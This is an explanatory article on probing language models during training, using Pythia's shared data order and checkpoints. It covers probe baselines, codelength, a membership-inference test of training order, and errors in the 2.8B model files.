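# Open Language Model Suites with Shared Data Order for Probing How Models Develop

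## Probing a model as it learns, and the trouble with comparing unrelated models

An open language model suite is a set of language models, usually in several sizes, that one group trains with a single documented recipe and releases together. Some groups also publish the training text and copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Researchers use these releases to study when in training a model comes to represent, for example, the difference between a noun and a verb, and whether a larger model does so sooner than a small one. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's internal activations. Probes take little compute to train, but they are easy to misread, especially when the models being compared have little in common.

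Before training starts, the developers choose a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates one after another using the tokens around it. These vectors are called activations. At each training step, the model predicts hidden tokens in a batch of text, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output, and they start out random. The size of each adjustment follows a learning-rate schedule, which typically rises over a short warm-up and then falls. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, and the checkpoint at step 0 is the model before any learning.

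### What a probe's score means

To probe a model, a researcher freezes its weights, runs labelled sentences through it, records the activations at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the resulting score as PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*<sub>O</sub>, *D*<sub>P</sub>), where *g* is the probe, *f* the model, *D*<sub>O</sub> the data that trained the model and *D*<sub>P</sub> the labelled data that trained the probe. The score therefore depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on the model.

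The simplest common choice for *g* is a linear probe. For a token with activation vector *h*<sub>i</sub>, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels *y*<sub>i</sub> by

$$p(y_i \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

where the matrix *A* has one row per label, *b* is a vector of offsets, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*. For English part-of-speech tagging with the usual 45 tags, *A* has 45 rows. A probe this simple can do little computing of its own, so people take its success as a sign that the information was already easy to reach in the activations.

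A probe can reach high accuracy even on a model that has learned nothing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, including one with random, untrained weights. With all the labelled data available, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech, and within 8 on supertags, a finer set of labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag. Their explanation is that a random network's activations still preserve the identities of nearby words, so a probe with enough labelled examples can memorize which words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words,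 and the untrained network beat every trained one.

One remedy is to run the same probe on a model with random weights and report the difference. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced another, the control task, which assigns every word type in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Language modeling doesn't require encoding these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real task alone would not show that the second probe is much better at memorizing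 random tags.

Neither remedy is complete. Belinkov pointed out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, yet *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents selectivity as the answer to misleading accuracy. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that two multilingual models with random weights beat the majority-label baseline mostly through word identity but fall far short of the trained versions. Subtracting the random-weights baseline therefore removes roughly what a probe can get from knowing the word, which may be more or less than the researcher wanted to remove.

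### Codelength

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced it with codelength. Suppose Alice and Bob both hold the activations, only Alice holds the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With *K* equally likely labels and *n* tokens, sending them without any model costs *n* log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. If the activations predict the labels, Alice can do better by sending a probe and then only the corrections it needs. The total cost is

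$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$$

Here θ stands for the probe's weights, α is a prior distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution learned in training. The first term is the probe's ordinary prediction loss in bits. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and it grows as β moves away from α. Training minimizes the sum, so *L* is both the loss and the measurement. Voita and Titov also give an online version in which Alice never sends the probe. She transmits the labels in growing blocks, and both sides retrain a probe on everything sent so far before coding the next block. The resulting code is shorter when the probe needs only a few examples to learn to predict the labels from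 the activations.

Codelength's advantage over accuracy is clearest at ELMo's bottom layer, which holds word vectors without context. The probe there was more accurate on random control tags than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control tags had the longer codelength, at 267 kilobits against 163. At the next layer, part-of-speech accuracy was only about 2 points higher for a trained ELMo than for one with random weights above the bottom layer (97.8% against 95.7%), while the online codelength was about 50% longer for the random model. Codelength is not infallible, though, and its two versions can disagree. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at the top layer, the variational formula above gave the random model a slightly shorter codelength than the trained one, while the online version gave it a clearly longer one.

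In work on checkpoints, codelength is easy to compare with a random baseline, which is the same network before training. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) divides the codelength at each checkpoint by the codelength at step 0. A measure that keeps changing is useful here because accuracy often levels off early. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a probe for morally loaded sentences on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model averaged about 95% accuracy across the layers by step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000. The noise level at which the probe broke down kept changing after step 4,000, although correcting for the larger activations in deeper layers flattened much of the late change.

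### The RoBERTa study

Developmental probing means training the same probe on many checkpoints of one model to see when, and in what form, information appears. In an early precursor that used no probe, Saphra and Lopez (2019) measured how strongly the activations of a recurrent language model correlated with parts of speech, semantic tags and topics during training. Chiang and colleagues (2020) probed checkpoints of ALBERT, a transformer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) established the usual form of this approach in *Probing Across Time*. They retrained the 125-million-parameter base version of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, for a million steps on 205 gigabytes of text, and kept about 62 checkpoints, most densely spaced at the start.

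They ran five packages of tests on the checkpoints. Only one involved training probes in the sense used here. Its probes were linear classifiers that took a weighted mix of all layers as input and predicted features such as parts of speech, syntactic relations and named entities. The other four were behavioural tests, which used the model's own predictions. One checked whether the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a near-identical ungrammatical one, another had it fill in masked facts, and the remaining two covered commonsense and simple reasoning. For each test, they recorded how many steps the model needed to reach 97% of its own best score.

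The model learned linguistic information first. The probes reached the 97% mark within a fifth of training, and the grammaticality tests reached it within about 36% on average. Most factual and commonsense tests took more than half of training, and their scores fluctuated a good deal along the way. Reasoning mostly did not appear. On one test, about whether things happen always or never, the untrained model scored highest and the score declined during training.

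That last case shows a problem with measuring an ability against its own best score. An ability that never develops can look as if the model had it from the start, so the speeds are meaningful only alongside the absolute scores and a baseline. Liu and colleagues supplied baselines, including a linear classifier on a random vector for each word. They also kept their probes linear because, in a pilot, probes with hidden layers scored close to the top even on RoBERTa with random weights. The linguistic probes may still have looked fast only because they had labelled training data and the factual tests did not. The grammaticality tests partly address this concern, since they involve no extra training and scores on most of them also rose early.

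Liu and colleagues tested whether the order depended on the training data. They retrained RoBERTa on Wikipedia, on news and on stories, and on corpora of 4, 12 and 36 gigabytes. The order stayed the same throughout, although factual scores depended heavily on the kind of text. But every model was RoBERTa-base, and each corpus got a single run, so the study could not show whether a model ten times larger would follow the same order, or how far the curves would shift if the same training started from different random weights. Each run took about 15 days on eight TPU cores, which explains the limited design. The University of Washington's *XLMR Across Time* later released 39 checkpoints of a replica of XLM-R base, a multilingual model, but these also came from one run at one size. More recently, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order of learning with checkpoints from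 several model families and sizes.

Studies also disagreed about whether a model's knowledge keeps improving during training. Chiang and colleagues found that linguistic and factual knowledge in ALBERT generally did not, while Liu and colleagues found that some factual knowledge in RoBERTa did. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the choice of tests, since the factual test behind the ALBERT result also levelled off early in RoBERTa. That explanation is plausible, but ALBERT and RoBERTa are also different models with different training recipes, and nobody at the time could hold the recipe fixed to find out how much it mattered.

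### Why unrelated models make poor comparisons

Keep the probe and its labelled data fixed, and write out what the score still depends on:

$$s = P(N, C, o, \tau, \lambda, \theta_0, t)$$

*N* is the model's size, together with the architecture that goes with it. *C* is the training corpus, *o* the order in which the model receives it, τ the tokenizer, λ the learning-rate schedule, θ<sub>0</sub> the initial weights and *t* the training step. If A and B are finished models from different developers, one could in principle turn A into B by swapping these seven things one at a time, and the resulting changes in score would add up to *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>. The researcher observes only the total. The individual changes are not well defined unless the order of swapping is specified, because a new tokenizer might matter a great deal to a small model and hardly at all to a large one. Belinkov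 noted that models tend to be trained on different corpora, which makes it hard to separate claims about models from claims about datasets.

Several of the seven are harder to match than they look. The same step number, for example, can mean different amounts of training when batch sizes differ. RoBERTa's developers used a recipe of 125,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per batch, while Liu and colleagues used a million steps with 256. Both come to 256 million sequences, but step 100,000 is 80% of the way through the first run and 10% of the way through the second. Counting tokens instead of steps helps only if the models share a tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that share architecture, data sources and starting weights but differ in tokenizer. A budget of 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer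 and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. They warn against comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3, two popular model families, to learn about tokenizers, because the models also differ in data, training length and architecture.

Model size can distort measurements. *Everyone Was Right*, a 2026 study of how models represent words, measures how far the directions that encode one property overlap with those that encode another. The overlap expected by chance is the number of dimensions the property occupies divided by the width of the activation vector. Ten dimensions out of 768 give 1.3%, and ten out of 2,048 give 0.5%, so a raw comparison across widths would show a difference even between models that had learned nothing. The study therefore pairs models from its two families by width.

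Adding more models does not solve the problem if the factors vary together. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compares nineteen models and finds that model family predicts their agreement better than tokenizer does. It also says that tokenizer may still contribute, and that the design cannot separate architecture, schedule and hyperparameters. Some researchers now avoid comparing unrelated models. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), for example, follows checkpoints of Apertus and of Pythia but interprets each model's checkpoints only relative to each other. Another solution, which takes more compute, is to train new models for the purpose. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports training three architectures on the same sequences at the same steps, with one tokenizer and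 six seeds.

### The families available before Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, surveyed the model families that researchers were using at the time and found that staying within a single developer's family was not enough to avoid these problems. Their clearest example is GPT-Neo, six open models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. They write that these models "strictly speaking do not form a suite" because they differ in architecture details, training code, tokenizer, and the setup and order of the data. Researchers commonly treated them as a suite anyway. Plotting their probe scores against model size would mix the effect of size with the effects of these other differences.

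Meta's OPT had nine sizes but no public training data, and fewer than ten intermediate checkpoints were available, for only three of the sizes. BLOOM came closer, because its developers mostly trained the models on data in a known, consistent order. When a run became unstable, however, they rewound it and skipped the text that had caused the problem, which left small undocumented differences in the data each size received. These differences hardly matter for average benchmark scores, but they matter more when checking whether a model had been trained on a particular sentence by a particular step.

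Unrelated models sometimes share a factor, usually because someone reused a component. OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, as Altıntaş and colleagues note, and Pythia uses the one from GPT-NeoX-20B. The best case for a cross-family comparison may be OPT-125M and the Pythia model now labelled 160M. Biderman and colleagues list the two as equivalent in architecture and in parameter count outside the embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors), and they matched Pythia's token budget to OPT's. The tokenizer and the corpus still differ, so if a probe scores higher on one model, size is ruled out as the reason but most other explanations remain.

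In 2022, a researcher could see that bigger models usually gave better probe scores but could say little about why. A larger model might learn the same things at the same point in training and represent them more cleanly, or it might learn them earlier. Telling these apart requires checkpoints from models of several sizes that have been trained on the same text by the same step. A trend across four or five sizes, with one run at each, might also be an accident of the random seeds, and only repeated training of the same model can show how much results vary by chance. If a representation changes sharply at some step, the cause might be the batches the model had just received, which nobody can check without a record of them. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia to supply that record and to give every size the same batches in the same order, with one run per size.

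## What Pythia holds fixed, and checks on that claim

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia at EleutherAI, an open research group. They first trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI later added 14M and 31M models because interpretability researchers wanted smaller ones. Outsiders' tests have mostly supported the claim of a shared data order. The exception is the 2.8B size, where one of the two models was trained on the wrong data and some of the public files are copies of another model's.

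### From raw text to batches

The training text is the Pile, 825 gibibytes of English from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. Models of all sizes use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Its developers trained the tokenizer on the Pile using byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols.

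EleutherAI's training software, GPT-NeoX, then shuffles the documents, joins them end to end with a special end-of-document token between them, cuts the resulting stream into sequences of equal length, and shuffles the sequences. Each sequence has 2,049 tokens, according to a March 2024 copy of the project's README kept by Ecosyste.ms. The model takes the first 2,048 tokens as input, which is the most it can take, and predicts the next token at each position, so the targets are tokens 2 to 2,049. The cuts don't follow document boundaries, so a sequence can begin mid-sentence and contain several unrelated documents.

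A batch consists of 1,024 sequences, and the optimizer updates the weights once per batch. A full run takes 143,000 steps:

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step}$$

$$2{,}097{,}152 \times 143{,}000 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens in all}$$

Biderman and colleagues chose the total of about 300 billion tokens to match GPT-3 and OPT. EleutherAI has published the shuffled, tokenized data, along with a script that extracts any batch. A researcher can look up exactly what the models trained on at step 64,217, or count how often a word had occurred by then. In the README, EleutherAI recommends downloading this data rather than tokenizing the Pile again. Downloading it avoids a problem with packing, where a single extra token near the start of the stream would move every later cut.

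Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia as two suites of the same eight model sizes, one on the standard Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, and a run covers about 90% of it, so word counts from the whole Pile will overestimate what these models trained on. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so a run of the same length makes about one and a half passes, with the second starting near step 98,700.

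Models within each suite see the training data in the same order, but the order differs between the two suites. From the first step, pythia-410m and pythia-410m-deduped trained on different batches drawn from partly different documents, and in the last third of training the deduplicated model was also repeating text. A difference between them might come from the duplicates, the repetition or the order. Biderman and colleagues suggest a cleaner comparison between checkpoints of a deduplicated model from shortly before and after the second pass begins. They found no sign that the second pass harmed benchmark performance.

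### The 154 checkpoints

Each run has a checkpoint at step 0, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The step 0 checkpoint gives each model size its own untrained baseline, which is required for probing. Step 512 comes after 1.07 billion tokens, and the evenly spaced checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart.

This grid is dense for most of training but thin around step 1,000, where models still change fast. It has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a probe's score jumps between steps 1,000 and 2,000, it's impossible to tell from the original checkpoints whether the jump took 50 steps or the full thousand. For *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the 160M model from a new seed and saved it every 50 steps from step 1,000 to step 3,000, which gives 41 checkpoints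 where Pythia has three.

### Why the batch size has to match

The first public release of Pythia, now called v0, used different batch sizes for different models. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, twice the size used for the other models, and took 71,500 steps to process the same amount of text.

Models of different sizes share a data order in the strict sense, with the same batch at the same step, only if they also share a batch size. If two models read the same sequences in the same order, but one uses batches of 1,024 and the other uses batches of 2,048, their training differs. After 2,048 sequences, the model with smaller batches has made two updates, and it computed the second using weights that the first had already changed. The model with larger batches has made one update, averaged over all 2,048 sequences.

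EleutherAI named the v0 checkpoints by the amount of text processed, so the step number in a label can differ from the number of updates. For example, the pythia-1.4b-v0 checkpoint labelled step1000 contains the weights after 500 updates.

The v0 learning-rate schedules also differed by model size, with the rate falling to 10% of its maximum by the end of training for sizes up to 2.8B, but to zero for 6.9B and 12B. If a probe found a late change in only the two largest models, either their size or the schedule could be the cause.

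Biderman and colleagues were not sure at first that one batch size would work for every model, because the usual advice is to train small models with small batches. Their batch of two million tokens is four to eight times the standard size for models under a billion parameters, but they ran into no convergence problems with it. They retrained both suites with a uniform batch size and with every learning rate falling to 10% of its maximum. The new release, v1, replaced the old one on March 31, 2023. It also added checkpoints before step 1,000, including step 0, and used a faster implementation of attention, the part of the model that combines information across tokens. Training one suite of eight models takes about 136,000 GPU-hours, so retraining both doubled the project's total compute to 544,280 GPU-hours.

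Biderman and colleagues reran their analyses on the new models, and EleutherAI reports that retraining did not affect benchmark scores. This is reassuring about final performance but is weak evidence about probe scores at a given step, where a mismatch in the number of updates would matter most. The v0 models are still available under names ending in "-v0". Some older documents use the size names from before January 2023, when the 160M model was called 125M.

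### What a shared order buys

Suppose a researcher trains the same probe on a small model A and a large model B at the same step, and wants to know whether B really does better. Each score is partly luck, and can be written as

$$s_A = \mu_A + d_A + e_A, \qquad s_B = \mu_B + d_B + e_B$$

Here μ is the average score that a model of this size would get over many possible training runs, *d* is the deviation caused by the particular batches this run received up to that point, and *e* is the deviation caused by everything else, such as the initial weights and the noise in training the probe. If *e* is independent of *d* and between the two models, the variance of the difference is

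$$\mathrm{Var}(s_B - s_A) = \sigma_{d_A}^2 + \sigma_{d_B}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{d_A}\sigma_{d_B} + \sigma_{e_A}^2 + \sigma_{e_B}^2$$

where each σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>. If the two models trained on independently shuffled data, ρ is zero. If they trained on the same batches, an unusual amount of legal text, say, will probably affect both models in similar ways. Then ρ is positive, and part of the noise cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

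Suppose, for illustration, that the batches contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points to each score, everything else contributes 0.3 points, and ρ is 0.8 when the order is shared. With separate orders, the variance of the difference is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.90, so the standard deviation is 0.95 points. With a shared order, the variance drops by 2 × 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.576 to 0.324, and the standard deviation is 0.57 points. A true difference of 1.2 points is about 2.1 standard deviations with a shared order and 1.3 with separate orders. To do as well with separate orders, the researcher would have to average about three runs of each size.

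How much a shared data order reduces the noise in comparisons between sizes depends on ρ. If small and large models respond to the same batches in unrelated ways, sharing them doesn't reduce the noise. Estimating ρ requires training with several different orders, so one run per size isn't enough. A shared order also doesn't reduce *e*, the variation due to initial weights. Models of different widths can't start from the same weights, so this variation remains in every comparison between sizes.

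Sharing the data order also has a benefit that doesn't depend on ρ: at any step, all sizes have had the same exposure to every word, construction and fact. If a probe for some rare construction works on the 1.4B model at step 10,000 but not on the 70M model, the reason can't be that the smaller model saw fewer examples. A single count of the training text can also be used for every model in the suite. Biderman and colleagues counted how often particular numbers and named entities had occurred before each checkpoint and related those counts to the models' accuracy.

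### One order is one draw

The same correlation makes it harder to say when something happens in training. Suppose that probe scores for syntax jump at step 1,000 in all eight sizes. Something in the last few hundred batches could have caused the jump in every size, since all eight models trained on those batches in the same order. The eight results are therefore not independent evidence that models learn syntax after about 2 billion tokens. With only one data order, each step number always comes with the same batches, so no analysis of the checkpoints can separate the effect of those batches from the effect of the amount of training.

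Adding sizes barely helps. In the invented example, average the scores of eight sizes at one step. If each size had its own order, the luck of the batches would contribute a standard deviation of 0.6/√8 ≈ 0.21 points to the average. With a shared order it contributes

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 7 \times 0.8}{8}} \approx 0.54$$

and with a hundred sizes the figure would still be 0.54.

Extreme batches should be rare, because each batch is a random sample of 1,024 sequences from a huge pool. Biderman and colleagues tested whether training order affects memorization. They gave the 12B model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it produced exactly the next 32. The number of memorized sequences in each group of 512 closely followed a Poisson distribution, as expected if memorized sequences turned up at random and at a constant rate throughout training. The researchers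 had expected the model to memorize more of the text from late in training.

That result concerns the finished model, but chance may matter more early in training. Dahiya and Blondin's retrained 160M model and EleutherAI's deduplicated 160M model differed in loss (average prediction error) on held-out text by 0.287 at step 1,000, and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. This is a single extra run, and the early gap could come from the initial weights as easily as from the batches. Still, it is a reason for caution about small differences in timing around step 1,000, where Pythia also has few checkpoints.

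The proper remedy is to train each size several times with new seeds. Biderman and colleagues decided against this because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in compute. Pythia's two suites offer a cheap partial check. If a jump occurs at step 1,000 in both pythia-410m and pythia-410m-deduped, which trained on different batches, the batches probably did not cause it. The check requires the two models to have had different data orders, which they did not at 2.8B.

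### Testing which order a model trained on

Training order leaves a faint trace in a finished model. A language model tends to give slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from early on, because later updates partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to help developers prove that someone else's product was built on their model. The title compares such a model to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written over with the old writing still faintly visible.

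To check a Pythia model against a given order, they took 100,000 random sequences of 64 tokens from the training data and looked up the step *t*<sub>i</sub> at which each sequence *x*<sub>i</sub> had occurred. They computed the log-probability of each sequence under the model μ and subtracted its log-probability under a reference model μ<sub>0</sub>. Then they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the result and the training step:

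$$r = \mathrm{Spearman}\left(\left\{\log \mu(x_i) - \log \mu_0(x_i)\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. It is 1 if sorting the sequences by adjusted probability puts them exactly in training order, and around 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

The reference model controls for the fact that some text is easier to predict, regardless of when it appeared in training. A good reference has trained on nearly the same text in a different order, so subtracting its log-probability removes most of this variation and leaves the effect of order. With a reference, the test needed about a tenth as much text as without one.

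To get a p-value from *r*, one converts it to

$$T = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares *T* with a t-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The only assumption about the data is that the developers shuffled it. In that case, a model that trained independently of this order has no systematic reason to favour its later sequences, whatever they contain. The correlations are typically tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with 100,000 sequences even *r* = 0.05 gives a p-value below 10<sup>−50</sup>.

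This is consistent with the earlier result on memorization. Reproducing 32 tokens exactly is rare and all-or-nothing, and the counts would look much the same if the rate drifted by a few percent over training, but the rank test can detect a small average tendency across all the sequences.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on the base models with at least 1.4B parameters, against both data orders. A very small p-value indicates that the model trained on that order. Blanks are combinations they did not report.

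| Model | p-value, standard order | p-value, deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b | 9.6 × 10<sup>−24</sup> | 0.15 |
| pythia-2.8b | 5.1 × 10<sup>−62</sup> | 0.35 |
| pythia-6.9b | 4.2 × 10<sup>−142</sup> | |
| pythia-12b | 1.3 × 10<sup>−184</sup> | 0.95 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1.2 × 10<sup>−60</sup> | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10<sup>−79</sup> |
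| pythia-6.9b-deduped | | 7.7 × 10<sup>−135</sup> |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10<sup>−158</sup> |

Every model matches its name except pythia-2.8b-deduped, which shows a strong trace of the standard data order and no trace of the deduplicated order. The v0 version of the same model matches its name, so the mistake probably happened when EleutherAI retrained the suite for v1. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the mistake by accident while testing their method on models whose training data they thought they knew.

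For the other models, these results are good independent evidence of a shared order at 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B. They don't cover the sizes from 70M to 1B. The test also can't confirm the order batch by batch, because the correlation would hardly change if one run had skipped a small amount of text, as happened with BLOOM.

### The 2.8B models

The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* followed up on this finding by comparing weights instead of probabilities. Its author resumed training from the published step-0 weights of pythia-2.8b-deduped on each version of the Pile in turn, then measured how close the results came to the published checkpoint. Both measures treat a model's weights as one long vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them.

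The author did not have the 64 GPUs that EleutherAI had used. With fewer GPUs, each one has to process several portions of a batch in turn and add up the results. Computers round after every addition, so grouping the additions differently gives slightly different weights. The closest attempt used 16 GPUs. Training on the standard Pile gave a cosine similarity of 0.999994 and a distance of 2.36, compared with 0.999992 and 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. The standard Pile also gave a closer match in each of the other setups the author tried with both.

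A gap of 0.27 is small when even the better attempt misses by 2.36, so the author ran a control on pythia-70m-deduped, which nobody suspects of being mislabelled. The deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected if the label is right, with a distance of 3.89 against 5.06 at step 128 and 113.34 against 121.67 at step 1,000.

Another experiment in the post weakens this evidence somewhat. On the 70M model at step 128, putting the deduplicated sequences in a different order gave a distance of 3.93, nearly the same as the 3.89 for the normal order. If the method can barely distinguish two orders of the same text, the 2.8B result can't confirm the exact order, though it may still reflect which version of the Pile the model trained on.

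The author also compared the published pythia-2.8b-deduped directly with the two v0 models. It was closer to the standard one at all four steps tested, and at the end of training its similarity was 0.456 to the standard model and 0.418 to the other. The author calls the overall evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Together with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup> from a completely different method, this evidence leaves little doubt that EleutherAI trained the model on the standard Pile.

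The problem barely showed in benchmark scores. At step 93,000, before the second pass begins, Biderman and colleagues' deduplicated models beat the standard ones on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 0.6 to 3 percentage points at every size except 2.8B, where both score 63.3%. Because the standard errors are about 0.7 points, this exception would have been easy to miss.

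The comparison with v0 also shows that a shared data order does little to determine a model's weights. At step 1,000, the similarity between pythia-2.8b-v0 and pythia-2.8b-deduped was 0.994, which implies that they started from nearly the same initial weights. If both then trained on the standard Pile in the same order, their similarity still fell to 0.456 by the end, barely above the 0.427 between the two v0 models that trained on different versions of the Pile. Small numerical differences, perhaps from the new attention code, seem to have been enough to cause this. So a probe's weights from one run can't be expected to work on another, even when the two runs share their batches and starting point.

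The blog post also describes a separate problem with the files. EleutherAI has uploaded the 2.8B models several times, in different formats, and some of the uploads contain the wrong weights:

| Repository | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b-v0 and pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | No problem found | No problem found |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final v0 weights | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final v0 weights |
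| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduplicated model | Files intact |
| pythia-2.8b and pythia-2.8b-deduped | Single-file formats have the same fault as the row above; the multi-part format copies the deduplicated model step by step | Files intact |

Most people would download from the last row. If the software loads one of the single-file versions of pythia-2.8b, a probe will get the same score at every step, so the model will appear fully trained from the start. If it loads the multi-part version, the scores will form a normal-looking curve, but they will be those of pythia-2.8b-deduped. A researcher who then compares the two models will see no effect from removing duplicates, because both sets of scores come from the same model.

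The copying also affects how to interpret the rank test, which gave very close p-values for pythia-2.8b (5.1 × 10<sup>−62</sup>) and pythia-2.8b-deduped (1.2 × 10<sup>−60</sup>). If Kuditipudi and colleagues downloaded the faulty files, they tested almost the same weights twice, so the result for pythia-2.8b is not independent evidence about the standard model.

According to the post, EleutherAI is repairing the corrupt files, but there is no clear public confirmation that it has finished. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an independent audit from 2026, covers several other errors in the Pythia repositories but not the ones at 2.8B. It does describe how EleutherAI handled a similar mistake. Until late February 2026, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m contained models trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI moved those to new names ending in "-deduped" and put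 standard models in their place. Someone who downloaded pythia-14m in 2025 and again in the summer of 2026 would therefore have two different models under one name. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still describes it as having no standard counterpart.

Until the 2.8B repair is confirmed, researchers can still include a 2.8B model in either suite. The evidence suggests that the intact checkpoints named pythia-2.8b-deduped belong with the standard models. For the deduplicated suite, researchers can use pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0, which matches its label. The v0 errors in batch size and final learning rate affected only other sizes, but this model has no checkpoints before step 1,000.

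### Checks before probing

A study should first record exactly which files it used. A name such as pythia-14m is not enough, because the files under that name can change. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, gives every version of a repository a commit identifier, and requesting that identifier always returns the same files. The file format also matters. According to EleutherAI's model cards, the final checkpoint, step143000, is identical to the default download, main. For the deduplicated 70M model, the 2026 audit found that the two match in the older PyTorch format but not in the newer safetensors format. The reason may be harmless, such as a later conversion, but a study that mixes the two formats should check for differences.

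Comparing file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, catches the crudest errors without running a model. Two checkpoints from different steps should never have the same hash, and neither should the standard and deduplicated versions of a model. EleutherAI lists a hash for the pythia-2.8b safetensors file, beginning ab496f1c, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since that upload, which may itself have been faulty. Hashes also miss near-copies, such as the standard 2.8B weights that are nearly identical to the deduplicated ones. Cosine similarity detects near-copies; it was 0.99 for that pair and should be far lower for two separate runs late in training.

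Another useful check, before training any probes, is to measure the loss on the same few thousand tokens of text at every checkpoint. Pythia's vocabulary table has just over 50,000 entries, so an untrained model that spreads its predictions about evenly should have a loss near ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. The loss should then fall steeply over roughly the first thousand steps. If the loss is the same at every checkpoint, the checkpoints are copies, and if it is low at step 0, the file isn't from step 0.

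None of these checks can detect a model that trained normally on the wrong data. That requires the rank test, which uses 6.4 million tokens per model at Kuditipudi and colleagues' settings. A prober should run it against both the standard and the deduplicated order, and for an intermediate checkpoint should use only sequences from steps before that checkpoint. The trace of the data order lasts long enough for this to work. In one of that group's tests, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after another 70,000, with a p-value around 10<sup>−66</sup>. The trace is weaker in smaller models, so a null result at 70M or 160M may only mean that the test needs more sequences.

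## What still differs between Pythia sizes

Pythia's sizes share their data, batch size and number of training steps, but they differ in network shape, learning rate and the scale of their starting weights, as well as in parameter count. EleutherAI also trained one size in a different number format. Any of these differences can cause two sizes to produce different probe curves.

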